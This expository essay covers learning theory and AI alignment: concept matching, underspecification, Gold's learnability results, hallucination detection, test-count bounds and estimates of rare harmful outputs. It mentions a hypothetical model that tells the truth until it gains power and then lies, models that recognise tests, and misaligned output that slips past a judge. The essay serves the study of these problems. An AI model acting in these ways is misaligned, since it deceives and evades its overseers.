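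These questions were about similarity and features, but a teacher checking for a match needs to know which cases the learner includes in the concept. Two people can disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin and still pick out exactly the same birds as finches. *Mind Melds* also points out that sharing a language requires at least some alignment of concepts. A 1973 study by William Labov, which Marti and colleagues cite, comes closer to showing a failed match. Labov found that people draw the line between cups and bowls in different places, and that they disagree more about untypical objects. A teacher who checks a learner's understanding of "cup" only with ordinary cups will miss that kind of difference. She may also see no reason to look for it if she expects two thirds of people to agree with her about anything.

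### What trained networks prefer

Training leads a neural network to one function among the many that fit the data, even though the network has no explicit list of concepts and their priors. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain why its success on new cases is puzzling. In classical learning theory, a program chooses from a class of functions. If the class is limited enough and the training sample large enough, every function in it will very probably have nearly the same error rate on new cases as on the sample, provided both come from the same distribution. Modern networks can represent so many functions that this guarantee gives no useful bound on their error, yet they can fit their training data perfectly and still do well on new cases.

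A popular explanation is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of training to find a simple function among those that fit the examples. According to *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), the common practice of keeping a network's weights small amounts to a strong preference for functions that a short program can compute. But as with "green" and "grue", simplicity here depends on the choice of language. Different programming languages make different programs short, and for finite data one can choose a language that makes almost any function simple.

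Even with an agreed measure, the simplest function that fits may be a *shortcut*, a rule that works on the training data for a reason the teacher didn't intend. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported that image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, relied heavily on texture where people rely on shape. Shown a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, the classifiers tended to answer "elephant". In ordinary photographs a cat's outline comes with a cat's fur, so the training labels fitted both a shape rule and a texture rule. When the researchers trained a network on pictures with altered textures, it relied more on shape.

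Two networks trained on the same data can also learn different functions. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google called this *underspecification*. They trained several copies of a model that differed only in the random seed, which sets chance elements such as the starting weights. The copies scored about equally well on an ordinary test but differed on "stress tests", for example on retinal photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) lists other stress tests that D'Amour's team described, such as comparing results across subgroups of the data, or changing an input in one specific way to see whether the output changes when it shouldn't.

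Underspecification remains a problem. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), a paper on medical imaging, uses simulations to show that differences between random seeds raise the amount of evidence needed to claim that one model is better than another. In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) describe modern language models as brittle on data that differ from their training data. They add that the usual corrections deal only with observed differences. Their method bounds how badly a model could do because of unobserved ones.

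In both the texture result and the stress tests, several rules fit the training data, and the network's bias determined which one it learned. A teacher who sees only the ordinary test score can't tell which rule that was.

### Whether capable learners converge

If very capable learners all ended up with roughly human concepts, the teacher would have much less to worry about. John Wentworth and David Lorell work on a version of this idea called *natural abstraction*. They suggest that the physical world has structure that makes some ways of summarising it useful to almost anyone. A standard example is the temperature of a gas, which captures most of what matters about trillions of molecules for nearly every purpose, so very different minds would have reason to form the concept. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, written in connection with this work, examines the still-open questions of whether different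 minds pick out the same concepts from their surroundings, how reliably, and under what conditions.

A related idea, the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, has more measurements behind it. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed it in 2024. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, its representation of that input. Huh and colleagues found that as models improve, they arrange inputs in increasingly similar ways, even when one model works with images and the other with text. They suggested that the models are approaching a common statistical model of reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but adds that researchers don't agree on what the models are converging to.

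Some of that evidence has since turned out to be unreliable. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that two common measurement practices make larger models look more alike. Several similarity scores rise with the length of the lists of numbers being compared, even if the two representations are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two networks of 12 layers give 144 pairs, and two of 48 layers give 2,304, so deeper networks are more likely to get a high score by chance.

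To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs, so that a picture of a dog might be paired with the caption for a bridge, and measured how much similarity remained. Once they accounted for that amount, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement disappeared. But the inputs closest to a given picture in one network still overlapped with those closest to it in the other far more than chance would explain, although the distances to those neighbours didn't match.

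Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the correction for choosing the best pair of layers may itself have removed the overall convergence, which would leave open whether it exists. On the other side, *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studies language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and finds that their representations agree most on hard problems, where their reasoning fails. On one similarity score, untrained models were more alike than trained ones, at 0.864 against 0.612. The paper concludes that the remaining similarity comes from shared architecture and shared data. Gröger and colleagues found that size inflates this score, so the comparison needs some care, but it does show that a high score can occur before a model has learned anything.

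Even so, agreement about neighbours is probably useful to a teacher, because it makes very alien concepts of everyday objects less likely. But it is much weaker than a match, since two networks could have the same neighbours for a picture of a mug and still place the boundary between cups and bowls differently.

 

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests looking more at how models use their representations in actual tasks, which would come closer to what the teacher needs to know.

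### From more hypotheses to more probability

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, thinks that no amount of evidence can justify trusting a language model. In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, he begins with the number of functions a large model could learn, which he considers infinite for all practical purposes. Any evidence, whether it comes from tests or from looking inside the model, covers only a tiny part of the situations the model could meet. He then compares two functions. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Both fit all the data from before that date. (The date has passed, but a later one would serve just as well.)

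For every aligned function, there are infinitely many misaligned ones of this kind. In the academic paper behind the article, Arvan concludes that misalignment is far more likely than alignment, no matter how much evidence researchers collect.

A finite set of answers fits infinitely many functions, but their number doesn't determine their total probability. Suppose we give a probability of 0.5 per cent to "truthful until tomorrow, then lies", 0.25 per cent to the same function with the switch one day later, and so on, halving each time. These probabilities add up to 1 per cent, which leaves 99 per cent for "always truthful". Similarly, there are infinitely many hypotheses in which gravity stops in some future year, but few people conclude that it will probably stop.

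Arvan needs a probability distribution that favours the misaligned functions as a group to get from "more functions" to "more probable". Equal probabilities won't work for an infinite set, because infinitely many equal positive probabilities add up to more than 1. They are possible for a real network, which can compute only finitely many functions because it has a finite number of parameters, each stored with limited precision. But if every way of labelling the unseen cases were equally probable, trained networks would do no better than chance on new inputs. They usually do much better, so training doesn't make all functions equally probable.

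This answers the claim that misalignment must be more probable, but it doesn't show that alignment is probable, because that also depends on the weighting. With the halving probabilities above, ten truthful days rule out the first ten functions and leave about 0.001 per cent for all the others. But a function that switches only after an event that never happens in testing, such as gaining control of a power grid, predicts the same test results as "always truthful", so the tests don't change the ratio between their probabilities. The teacher has little reason to worry if the prior probability of such functions was 1 per cent, but if it was 60 per cent, even a million passed tests will not reduce their share relative to "always truthful".

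We have long experience of simple laws of gravity continuing to hold, but it is less clear what to expect of a trained network, whose preferences come from its architecture, data and training algorithm. Appealing to simplicity doesn't settle this, because the classical theorems concern simple *classes* of functions, while the new explanations concern simple individual functions. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out this difference, and add that no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual function with success on new cases. In their view, calling the explanation "simplicity" presents a substantial assumption as if it were a familiar principle.

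Even if networks are biased toward simple functions, the intended one may not be the simplest. "Say what the person rating the answer will approve of" fits a lot of training data about as well as "tell the truth", and nobody has shown which is simpler for a network to learn. The texture result shows that the easier rule can be the wrong one. In other experiments, narrow fine-tuning changed a model's behaviour far outside the trained task, which is another reason not to assume that networks have the bias we want.

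Researchers can study the weighting directly by training many copies of a model and counting how many behave in each way on new cases, as D'Amour and colleagues did on a small scale. The counts are evidence of which functions training tends to produce. But researchers can see differences between the copies only on the cases they test, and if all the copies share the same unintended rule, comparing them will not reveal it.

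## Reaching the right concept without being able to know it

A learner's bias matters most when the lesson is short, because a teacher who keeps adding examples can correct a wrong first guess. E. Mark Gold's 1967 paper *Language Identification in the Limit* gives a mathematical model of a lesson that never ends. Gold wrote about languages, which he treated as sets of sentences, but the model fits other concepts just as well.

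The teacher chooses a concept from a class that the learner knows, and shows examples of it one at a time. She may choose the order and repeat examples, but she must eventually show every one. After each example the learner guesses the concept, and nobody tells it whether the guess is right. The learner *identifies the concept in the limit* if, after some finite number of examples, it always makes the same correct guess. To identify a class, it must do this for every concept in the class and every order the teacher might choose.

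### Guessing from a list

Suppose every whole number eventually appears as an example, labelled "belongs" or "does not belong". Gold's learner has a list of all the concepts in the class. After each example, it guesses the first concept on the list that fits all the examples so far.

This learner always succeeds. Suppose the intended concept is 40th on the list. Each of the 39 concepts above it differs from it on at least one number. When that number turns up, its label rules out the wrong concept, so all 39 are ruled out after finitely many examples. The intended concept is never ruled out, because the labels come from it. Once the other 39 are gone, it is the first concept on the list that fits the examples, and the learner guesses it from then on.

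No other learner is faster than Gold's on some concepts without being slower on others. Suppose another learner guesses the right concept while Gold's learner is still guessing a different one. That different concept also fits all the examples, so the teacher could have had it in mind, and then Gold's learner would have been right and the other learner wrong. Achille and Soatto repeat this argument but call the method "utterly useless in practice" because the time and memory it needs grow so quickly.

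The proof relies on the number 40, but the learner doesn't know which entry on the list is the teacher's, so it doesn't know this number. Suppose the class consists of "multiples of 3" and every version of it with a cut-off, such as "multiples of 3 up to a million", and "multiples of 3" comes first on the list. If the teacher means "multiples of 3", the learner is right from the first example onward. But it can never exclude the cut-offs above the largest number it has seen, so it can't tell whether the teacher will accept the next multiple of 3.

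### When a learner can announce success

The same learner can become certain if the teacher means "multiples of 3 up to a million". It guesses "multiples of 3" until it sees a multiple of 3 above a million labeled "does not belong". Once it has seen that 999,999 belongs and 1,000,002 does not, only one concept in the class fits, and the learner can announce that it has finished.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* calls a hypothesis *verifiable* if, whenever it is true, finitely many observations eventually rule out all the alternatives. It calls a hypothesis *refutable* if, whenever it is false, finitely many observations eventually rule it out. In the class with cut-offs, "multiples of 3" is refutable but not verifiable, while "multiples of 3 up to a million" is both. The encyclopedia uses William James's phrase "no bell tolls" for cases where success comes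 without a signal. Whether there is a signal can therefore depend on which concept in the class is right.

A learner who refuses to name a concept until the examples rule out every alternative may never reach the right one. The encyclopedia compares two ornithologists who want to know whether all ravens are black. The bold one says yes after seeing one black raven and retracts that answer if a raven of another colour appears. The sceptical one answers only when the evidence proves the answer. If some raven is white, both eventually reach the right answer. If all the ravens they see are black, the bold one is right from the first bird on, while the sceptical one never answers.

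The same reasoning gives an unusual reply to Goodman's puzzle about green and grue. Suppose emeralds are either all green or all grue for some switching date. A learner that guesses "green" until a blue emerald appears will settle on the truth either way. A learner that always guesses "grue" with the earliest switching date not yet ruled out will never reach "green", even if every emerald is green. This doesn't contradict Gold's proof, because putting infinitely many concepts ahead of "green" leaves it with no place on the learner's list. The argument doesn't assume that "green" is simpler or has a longer record of use, so someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to accept it too. But it does depend on which alternatives the learner considers, and with some other sets of colour words it favours "grue".

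A learner can settle on the right answer to some questions that no finite number of observations can prove or refute. Suppose that either all but finitely many swans are white, or all but finitely many are black. After 100 white swans and 50 black ones, either group could be the exceptions, and no later sighting can change that. But a learner can keep its current guess until more than 70 per cent of the swans seen so far have the other colour, and then switch. Because the exceptions eventually run out, the usual colour's share will pass 70 per cent and stay above it, so the learner will end up keeping the right guess.

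A stricter standard, *finite identification*, requires the learner to stop at some point and declare its guess correct. Angluin's exact identification is a standard of this kind. According to *Formal Learning Theory Kernel*, a set of online notes, some classes that allow identification in the limit do not allow finite identification. The multiples of k do allow it when the examples are labelled, because finitely many labels can rule out every rival.

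### Positive examples only

If the teacher shows only numbers that belong, Gold's learner can fail on the multiples of k. If its list begins with "multiples of 1" (all whole numbers), no positive example can rule that concept out, so the learner never gets past it. Achille and Soatto point out that reordering the list doesn't help. Wherever "multiples of 1" appears, infinitely many other concepts come after it, and the learner can never reach them.

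They present this as a concept that positive examples cannot teach, but they later acknowledge that their argument applies only to learners that work down a list. Another learner succeeds by taking the greatest common divisor of all the numbers it has seen. The table compares the two learners when the teacher means "multiples of 3".

| New example | First fit on the list 1, 2, 3, ... | Greatest common divisor | Values of k that still fit |
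|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 12 |
| 18 | 1 | 6 | 1, 2, 3, 6 |
| 30 | 1 | 6 | 1, 2, 3, 6 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 1, 3 |

The divisor learner always reaches the right concept eventually. If the teacher means "multiples of k", then k divides every example, so it also divides their greatest common divisor, and the guess can never fall below k. Eventually k itself appears as an example, and from then on the greatest common divisor is k. The learner who concluded "multiples of 6" from 12, 18 and 30 was using this method and would have reached the intended concept if the teacher had kept giving examples.

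The divisor learner still gets no signal that it has reached the right concept. Each new guess divides the old one, so a learner that starts at 12 can change its guess at most three times, for instance from 12 to 6 to 3 to 1. But at 3, it can't tell whether another change is coming, because a teacher with "all numbers" in mind might show it 7 next. The only concept it can ever be sure of is "all numbers", because once the examples have no common divisor above 1, nothing else fits.

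Even with only two possible concepts, there can be no fixed number of examples that guarantees a correct guess. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) uses the set of all strings of letters and the set of all strings of even length. A similar pair is "all numbers" and "even numbers". The learner should guess "even numbers" until an odd number appears and "all numbers" after that, which works in the limit for both concepts. But a teacher who means "all numbers" can begin with as many even ones as she likes, and the learner will guess wrong until she shows an odd one. If each example were labelled as inside or outside the concept, a single odd number would be enough to identify it.

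### Classes that defeat every learner

Gold also proved that no learner can identify a class in the limit from positive examples alone if the class contains every finite set and at least one infinite set.

To see why, consider the class made up of every finite set of numbers and the set "multiples of 3", and suppose some learner could identify every concept in it. The teacher shows 3 repeatedly. This would be a valid way to teach {3}, so the learner must eventually guess {3}. The teacher then keeps showing 6 until the learner guesses {3, 6}, then 9 until it guesses {3, 6, 9}, and so on. Continued forever, this series includes every multiple of 3, so it is a valid lesson in "multiples of 3". But the learner changes its guess infinitely often, so it never settles on that concept.

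The finite sets would be easy to learn on their own, because a learner can guess the set of numbers it has seen so far and will be right once every member has appeared. It won't know when that has happened, and *Formal Learning Theory Kernel* attributes Gold's theorem to this lack of a signal. That can't be the whole explanation, because the divisor learner also lacks one and still succeeds.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove the same result without finite sets, using arithmetic progressions of integers. Some start at a certain number and go up, and others extend in both directions. The teacher shows 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on until the learner guesses "all integers from 0 up". She then adds −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "all integers from −1 up", then does the same with −2, and so on. She ends up showing every integer, and again the learner never settles on a guess. No learner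 can identify every concept in this collection, even though the concepts look hardly more complicated than "multiples of k".

*A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) shows that some classes of concepts can't be learned even by a learner that may name two concepts at a time. In its proof, the teacher keeps switching between concepts, and which one the learner finally fails on depends on the learner's own guesses.

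In 1980, Dana Angluin found the condition that separates the learnable classes from the others. Every concept in the class needs a *tell-tale*, a finite set T of its members such that

no concept in the class both contains T and is a proper subset of the intended concept.

For "multiples of 3", the single number 3 is a tell-tale. Any "multiples of k" that contains 3 has k equal to 1 or 3, so it contains every multiple of 3. In Gold's class, "multiples of 3" has no tell-tale, because any finite set of its members is a smaller concept in the class. "All integers" has no tell-tale in the class of progressions, because any finite set of integers also fits a progression that starts at its lowest member.

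Tell-tales protect a learner from guessing too large a concept. The learner works down its list as before, but now guesses the first concept that fits the examples and whose tell-tale has fully appeared. If a concept higher on the list contains all of the intended one and more, part of its tell-tale lies outside the intended concept and never appears, so the learner passes over the larger concept. Any other wrong concept higher on the list lacks some member of the intended one, and the learner rules it out when that member appears. If a concept has no tell-tale, the teacher can use the smaller concepts inside it to keep the learner changing its mind, as she did with the finite sets.

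A tell-tale rules out the smaller rival concepts, but larger ones such as "all numbers" may still fit the examples. The learner therefore can't use the tell-tale to confirm that it has found the right concept.

Achille and Soatto cite Gold's theorem to extend their point about positive examples from list-based learners to all learners. A footnote limits the theorem to classes that contain every finite concept and at least one infinite one. The sets of multiples of k are all infinite, so the theorem doesn't apply to them and doesn't rule out the divisor learner.

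The theorem also became well known in the debate about how children learn to talk. Johnson (2004) describes the argument that, if children get no negative information, something else must keep them from acquiring a language larger than the one around them, and it must be innate. He adds that people disagree about what the theorem shows. The theorem applies to learners that must succeed with every concept in a large class, whatever order the teacher presents the examples in. Children may consider fewer languages or hear more helpful examples, and the theorem doesn't show where these advantages come from.

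### The teacher's side

In Gold's model, the learner states its guess. A teacher who sees the guess "multiples of 3" knows that it is currently right. If she also knows that the learner uses the greatest common divisor, she knows the guess will stay right.

Achille and Soatto consider a learner that doesn't openly state its guess. In their definition, a learner *understands* a concept if, from some point on, it always produces the same correct encoding of it, such as a program that sorts every case. This is the same as identification in the limit, so a learner can understand a concept after finitely many examples. But the teacher generally can't see the encoding, so she has to rely on the learner's answers.

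Their example is π. Its digits never end, but a short program can produce all of them, so a machine could find such a program after seeing only the first few hundred digits. But however many more digits the teacher checks, she can't rule out that a later one will be wrong.

This combines doubt about which program the machine has with doubt about whether it will keep that program. A machine that is still learning might have the right program now and replace it later. If the machine is frozen, only the first doubt remains, and a teacher who could read the program might resolve it.

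Knowing how a learner is built can also show that it will never arrive. Achille and Soatto prove this for "even number" and a neural network that has no recursion, is built from the usual operations and receives each number as a single value. The numbers that such a network accepts form finitely many intervals, so above some size it must accept every number or none. A teacher who knows this can be sure that there is no match, even if the network has been right about every number she has tried. (A network that reads the digits one by one can get round this by looking only at the last.)

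When the teacher can't see inside the learner, Achille and Soatto recommend *continuous validation*, in which the teacher keeps testing and treats the concept as understood until an answer shows otherwise. They consider systems that must recognise a particular person and not be fooled by an impostor's imitation. In their account, a system that can choose its own challenges will have permanently ruled out the impostor after some finite number of them. Nobody can tell when this has happened, so the challenges have to continue.

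Continuous validation catches an error only after the machine has made it. That may be good enough if the error is a wrong digit that someone can correct, but is much less so if it is an irreversible action. The teacher also needs another way to get the right answer. To check the trillionth digit of π, for example, she has to compute it independently.

### Detecting errors in the limit

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) uses Gold's model to examine whether a program could do the checking instead. The intended concept is now the set of all true statements, and a language model *hallucinates* if it can produce any statement outside that set. A detector sees true statements one at a time and can check whether the model would produce a given statement. After each example, it gives a verdict of "hallucinates" or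 "does not hallucinate". It succeeds if its verdicts are all correct from some point on.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that a hallucination detector exists for a class of concepts if and only if some learner can identify that class in the limit from positive examples. One half of the proof turns a learner into a detector. After 1,000 examples, for instance, the detector checks the first 1,000 statements on a list of all possible statements. If the model would produce one that the learner's current guess excludes, the detector reports a hallucination. Once the learner has settled on the right concept and the search has gone far enough down the list, the verdict is correct from then on.

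The other half turns a detector into a learner. The learner takes the concepts near the top of its list that fit the examples and tests each with the detector as if it were a language model's output. If a concept contains statements outside the intended one, the detector eventually reports them as hallucinations. If a concept leaves out part of the intended one, it stops fitting when a missing statement appears among the examples. The learner guesses the first concept that passes both tests, and after enough examples this is the intended one.

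Karbasi and colleagues mention the multiples of k as a class with no detector, which appears to be a mistake. The class meets Angluin's condition, so by their theorem it must have a detector. One could compute the greatest common divisor of the examples and search the model's output for a number that isn't a multiple of that divisor.

If the detector also sees labelled errors, however, it can succeed for every countable class, and it needs no learner. It checks whether the model would produce each false statement it is shown. Once it finds one that the model would produce, it reports a hallucination, and until then it reports that the model does not hallucinate. If the model does hallucinate, one of its false statements will eventually appear among the labelled errors, and the detector will find it.

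This detector reports a hallucination only after finding a false statement, so that report is final. Until then, it reports by default that the model does not hallucinate. If the model is flawless, this verdict is correct from the start, but the detector would give the same verdict for a model whose first false statement comes after a billion correct ones. A developer deciding whether to release a model therefore gets no date by which the verdict will be reliable and no estimate of how often the model errs.

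Karbasi and colleagues take their results as support for training with human feedback, and call explicit negative examples fundamentally necessary for automated detection. The theorem supports using negative examples, but they are necessary only for classes that fail Angluin's condition. The guarantee also assumes that every false statement eventually appears with a correct label, which no team of experts could provide. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples a reliable detector needs and whether detection would still work if some labels were wrong. They also suggest the more modest goal of detecting whether hallucinations exceed a chosen frequency.

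### Correct examples from a wrong concept

A detector of this kind checks only for outputs that don't belong, so a model that produced nothing but the number 3 would pass as a producer of multiples of 3. Kleinberg and Mullainathan have shown how much easier it is to produce correct examples than to have the right concept.

In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's "Language Generation in the Limit", the learner sees only positive examples and gets no feedback. After each example, it produces a new member of the intended concept instead of naming the concept. The paper proves that a single method eventually produces only correct new members for every class whose concepts can be put in a list, as long as each concept is infinite. Gold's and Angluin's results show that identifying the concept is not possible for every such class. If the class consists of "all numbers" and "even numbers", for example,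 a learner that keeps producing new even numbers is right whichever concept the teacher means, without having to find out which.

*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) outlines the general method, in which the learner picks out a chain of concepts that fit the examples, each contained in the ones before it. After n examples, the learner looks at the first n concepts on its list, finds the last one that is in the chain, and produces a new member of that concept. Once the intended concept is permanently in the chain, it contains every later concept in the chain, so the learner's outputs belong to the intended concept.

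Suppose the teacher means "multiples of 3" and the list is again the multiples of 1, 2, 3 and so on. After 12, 18 and 30, the learner can look only at the first three concepts. "Multiples of 3" isn't in the chain yet, because it isn't contained in "even numbers", which also fits. The learner therefore produces an even number, which might be a wrong one such as 14. If the next three examples are 24, 36 and 42, the learner can look as far as "multiples of 6", which is contained in all the earlier concepts that fit. It might now produce 48. Every number it can produce from this concept is correct, although the concept is wrong, so a teacher who saw only these numbers would not detect the error.

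Avoiding errors can reduce variety. Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that the method may draw on ever thinner parts of the intended concept, which they compare to *mode collapse*, where a generative model produces only a narrow range of outputs. They left open whether a learner could avoid errors and still cover the whole concept. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, answered this for examples drawn at random from the intended concept. For most classes, no learner can do both from positive examples alone. Their proof covers a large family of generators, including those that, like today's language models, predict a text one piece at a time. If the learner also sees negative examples, it can do both in the limit for every class whose concepts can be put in a list.

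## What a passed test shows about cases not tested

A teacher who relies on a detector that is right in the limit never learns how many tests are enough. She can calculate a number if she accepts a low error rate instead of an exact match and tests the learner on cases drawn at random.

Suppose the learner is a frozen program that is wrong on a fraction e of all cases. It passes each random test with probability 1 − e. If the tests are independent, its chance of passing n of them in a row is

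(1 − e)^n

A program with an error rate of 0.1 per cent has just under a 5 per cent chance of passing 3,000 random tests, and a program with a higher error rate has an even smaller chance. So if a program passes all 3,000, the teacher can say with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is below 0.1 per cent. As a rule of thumb, if a program passes every test, the upper limit on its error rate at that confidence is 3 divided by the number of tests.

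| Passes without a failure | Error rate, at 95% confidence | Failures this still allows in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | below 1% | about 100,000 |
| 3,000 | below 0.1% | about 10,000 |
| 30,000 | below 0.01% | about 1,000 |
| 3 million | below 1 in a million | about 10 |
| 30 million | below 1 in 10 million | about 1 |

To get down to a single expected failure, the teacher needs three times as many tests as there will be uses.

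How far to trust a pass depends on what the teacher had reason to expect beforehand. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 programs are wrong on 1 case in 1,000 and the other 100 are never wrong. About 45 of the faulty programs will pass all 3,000 tests, along with the 100 flawless ones, so nearly a third of the programs that pass are faulty. "95 per cent confidence" therefore doesn't mean that a program that passes has a 95 per cent chance of being good.

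In the running example, random testing works well. Between 1 and 100 there are 33 multiples of 3 and 16 multiples of 6, so the two concepts disagree on 17 numbers. Ten random tests miss all 17 about 16 per cent of the time, and twenty tests miss them about 2 per cent of the time. But if the learner's concept is "multiples of 3, except 300,000" and the numbers run up to a million, 3,000 random tests will miss the exception 99.7 per cent of the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding it, the teacher would need about three million random tests, more than it would take to try every number once.

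Such exceptions can arise naturally. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) compares two concepts about pairs of numbers, "the left one is larger" and "the left one is at least as large", which differ only on ties. If a computer picks each number uniformly at random from the roughly 4.3 billion 32-bit values, a tie comes up about once in 4.3 billion pairs. A teacher who relies on random pairs will almost certainly never see the difference, though one test would reveal it if the teacher thought to try a tie.

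### From testing to learning

Valiant's probably approximately correct learning extends this calculation to a learner that is still choosing among concepts. Call a concept bad if its error rate is above ε. Any one bad concept fits m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. If the hypothesis class contains H concepts, the chance that at least one bad concept fits all the examples is at most

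H × (1 − ε)^m

Once m is large enough to push this below δ, the learner can pick any concept that fits the examples, and with probability at least 1 − δ it will not be a bad one.

Suppose the class is "multiples of k" with k from 1 to 100, and again set ε to 0.01 and δ to 0.05. About 760 examples are then enough, compared with 300 for testing a single concept chosen in advance. The learner needs more because any of the hundred candidates might fit by luck. If the class contains every possible concept over the numbers from 1 to 100, the formula gives about 7,200 examples, even though there are only 100 cases. The learner again needs a bias, and the formula shows how the sufficient number of examples grows as that bias weakens.

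Counting concepts doesn't work for infinite classes. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis replaced the count with the *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases that the concepts in a class can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "every number from t upwards" have dimension 1, because they can include or exclude any single number, but no such rule includes 5 and leaves out 8. The number of examples a learner needs grows roughly in proportion to the dimension, even if the class is infinite.

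### Where the guarantee gives out

All of this assumes fresh, independent tests. A learner that has already seen the test cases can pass from memory, as Poole and Mackworth's agent N would. Even if the learner hasn't seen them, developers can get a misleading result by testing many versions of a program and reporting only the best score. If they try 100 versions on the same 3,000 questions, and each version is wrong on 1 case in 1,000 with errors unrelated to the others', at least one will get a perfect score about 99 per cent of the time. And if the 3,000 questions are 100 questions in 30 wordings each, and the program treats all the wordings alike, the passes support only the claim that its error rate is below 3 per cent.

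The tests must also come from the same distribution as the inputs the program will receive in use. György and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Zhang and colleagues on small logic puzzles. Networks that scored perfectly on new puzzles from the training distribution fell to chance on puzzles from a different one, although the rules of logic were the same. Underspecified models and models that recognise tests can also violate this condition.

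The average error rate is a good guide to harm only if all errors are about equally harmful. An assistant that misspells a name in 1 email out of 10,000 and one that deletes a customer's records in 1 session out of 10,000 are equally likely to pass a test. The average is also a poor guide if someone chooses the cases deliberately, because a user who has found the one question that a model answers dangerously can ask it every day.

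Some guarantees don't depend on the distribution of cases. In *online learning*, the learner classifies cases one at a time and hears the right answer after each, and an opponent may choose the cases. One method is to take a majority vote among all the concepts that have been right so far. Whenever the majority is wrong, the learner can rule out at least half of the remaining concepts. A learner that starts with 100 concepts, one of them the teacher's, therefore makes at most six mistakes, however many cases it sees. Identification in the limit generally has no such bound.

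The bound limits the number of mistakes but not their timing. Suppose only two concepts are left, "multiples of 3" and "multiples of 3 up to a million". The learner will make at most one more mistake, but it may come after a billion correct answers, when the first multiple above a million turns up. The online post *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning* applies this to AI safety and points out that the one mistake could happen on a "pivotal decision". If the learner has seen nothing similar before, we can't expect it to get that decision right.

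### Software that must almost never fail

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines the limits of passed tests for systems such as aircraft controls. These systems are usually required to have a failure probability of between one in ten million and one in a billion over a flight of one to ten hours.

If a system fails once in a billion ten-hour flights, the average wait for a failure is ten billion hours, or about 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once cuts the wait to about 114 years, but one failure is far too little evidence for a good estimate of the rate. By the rule of thumb above, claiming this rate with 95 per cent confidence would take thirty billion hours of testing without a failure.

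Repairing each bug and extrapolating from the improvement does not make the testing time practical, because testing finds the frequent bugs first and each remaining one takes longer to show up. Butler and Finelli tried this approach on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input was 98 per cent after the first repair and 0.08 per cent after the sixth. They fitted a trend and, assuming ten inputs a second, estimated that someone would have to remove 23 bugs before the program met the aircraft standard. Finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the estimated time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

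Systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly are an exception. If a program receives one input a day in use and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time drops from over a million years to about 16 months. Butler and Finelli didn't think this would help much in practice, because flight controls take ten or more inputs a second and slower systems usually need longer to process each input. Somebody also has to check whether each answer is right, which can take longer than producing it.

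A language model could be such an exception for some purposes, since a developer can run many copies in parallel and grade the answers with another program. But the number of uses is also enormous, and the grader makes mistakes.

### Estimating rare behaviour in language models

A language model that passes a test case may still fail the same case later, because models usually pick their words partly at random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

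Asking everything 10,000 times is expensive, so they used *importance sampling*. They altered the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, which gives harmful answers much more often, and then corrected for the alteration:

estimated probability of harm = average of h(x) × p(x) ÷ q(x)

The average runs over answers x from the unsafe version. h(x) is 1 if a judge considers x harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the probability that the original model gives x, and q(x) is the probability that the unsafe version does. If the unsafe version gives a harmful answer a thousand times as often as the original, each occurrence of that answer counts as a thousandth.

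The method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. At that rate, 500 answers from the original model would contain no harmful ones about 95 per cent of the time. Overall, the method matched the estimates from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

The same experiments show that a model's risk of answering harmfully can differ greatly between similar wordings of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19 per cent with the worst rewording. A teacher who had tested only the original wording, even thousands of times, would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers.

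The method requires access to the model's weights, which outsiders often don't have. It also depends on its judge to recognise harmful output, and Angell and colleagues note that a sufficiently capable misaligned system might produce harmful output that the judge misses. They tested only single exchanges with fairly small models that don't reason at length before answering.

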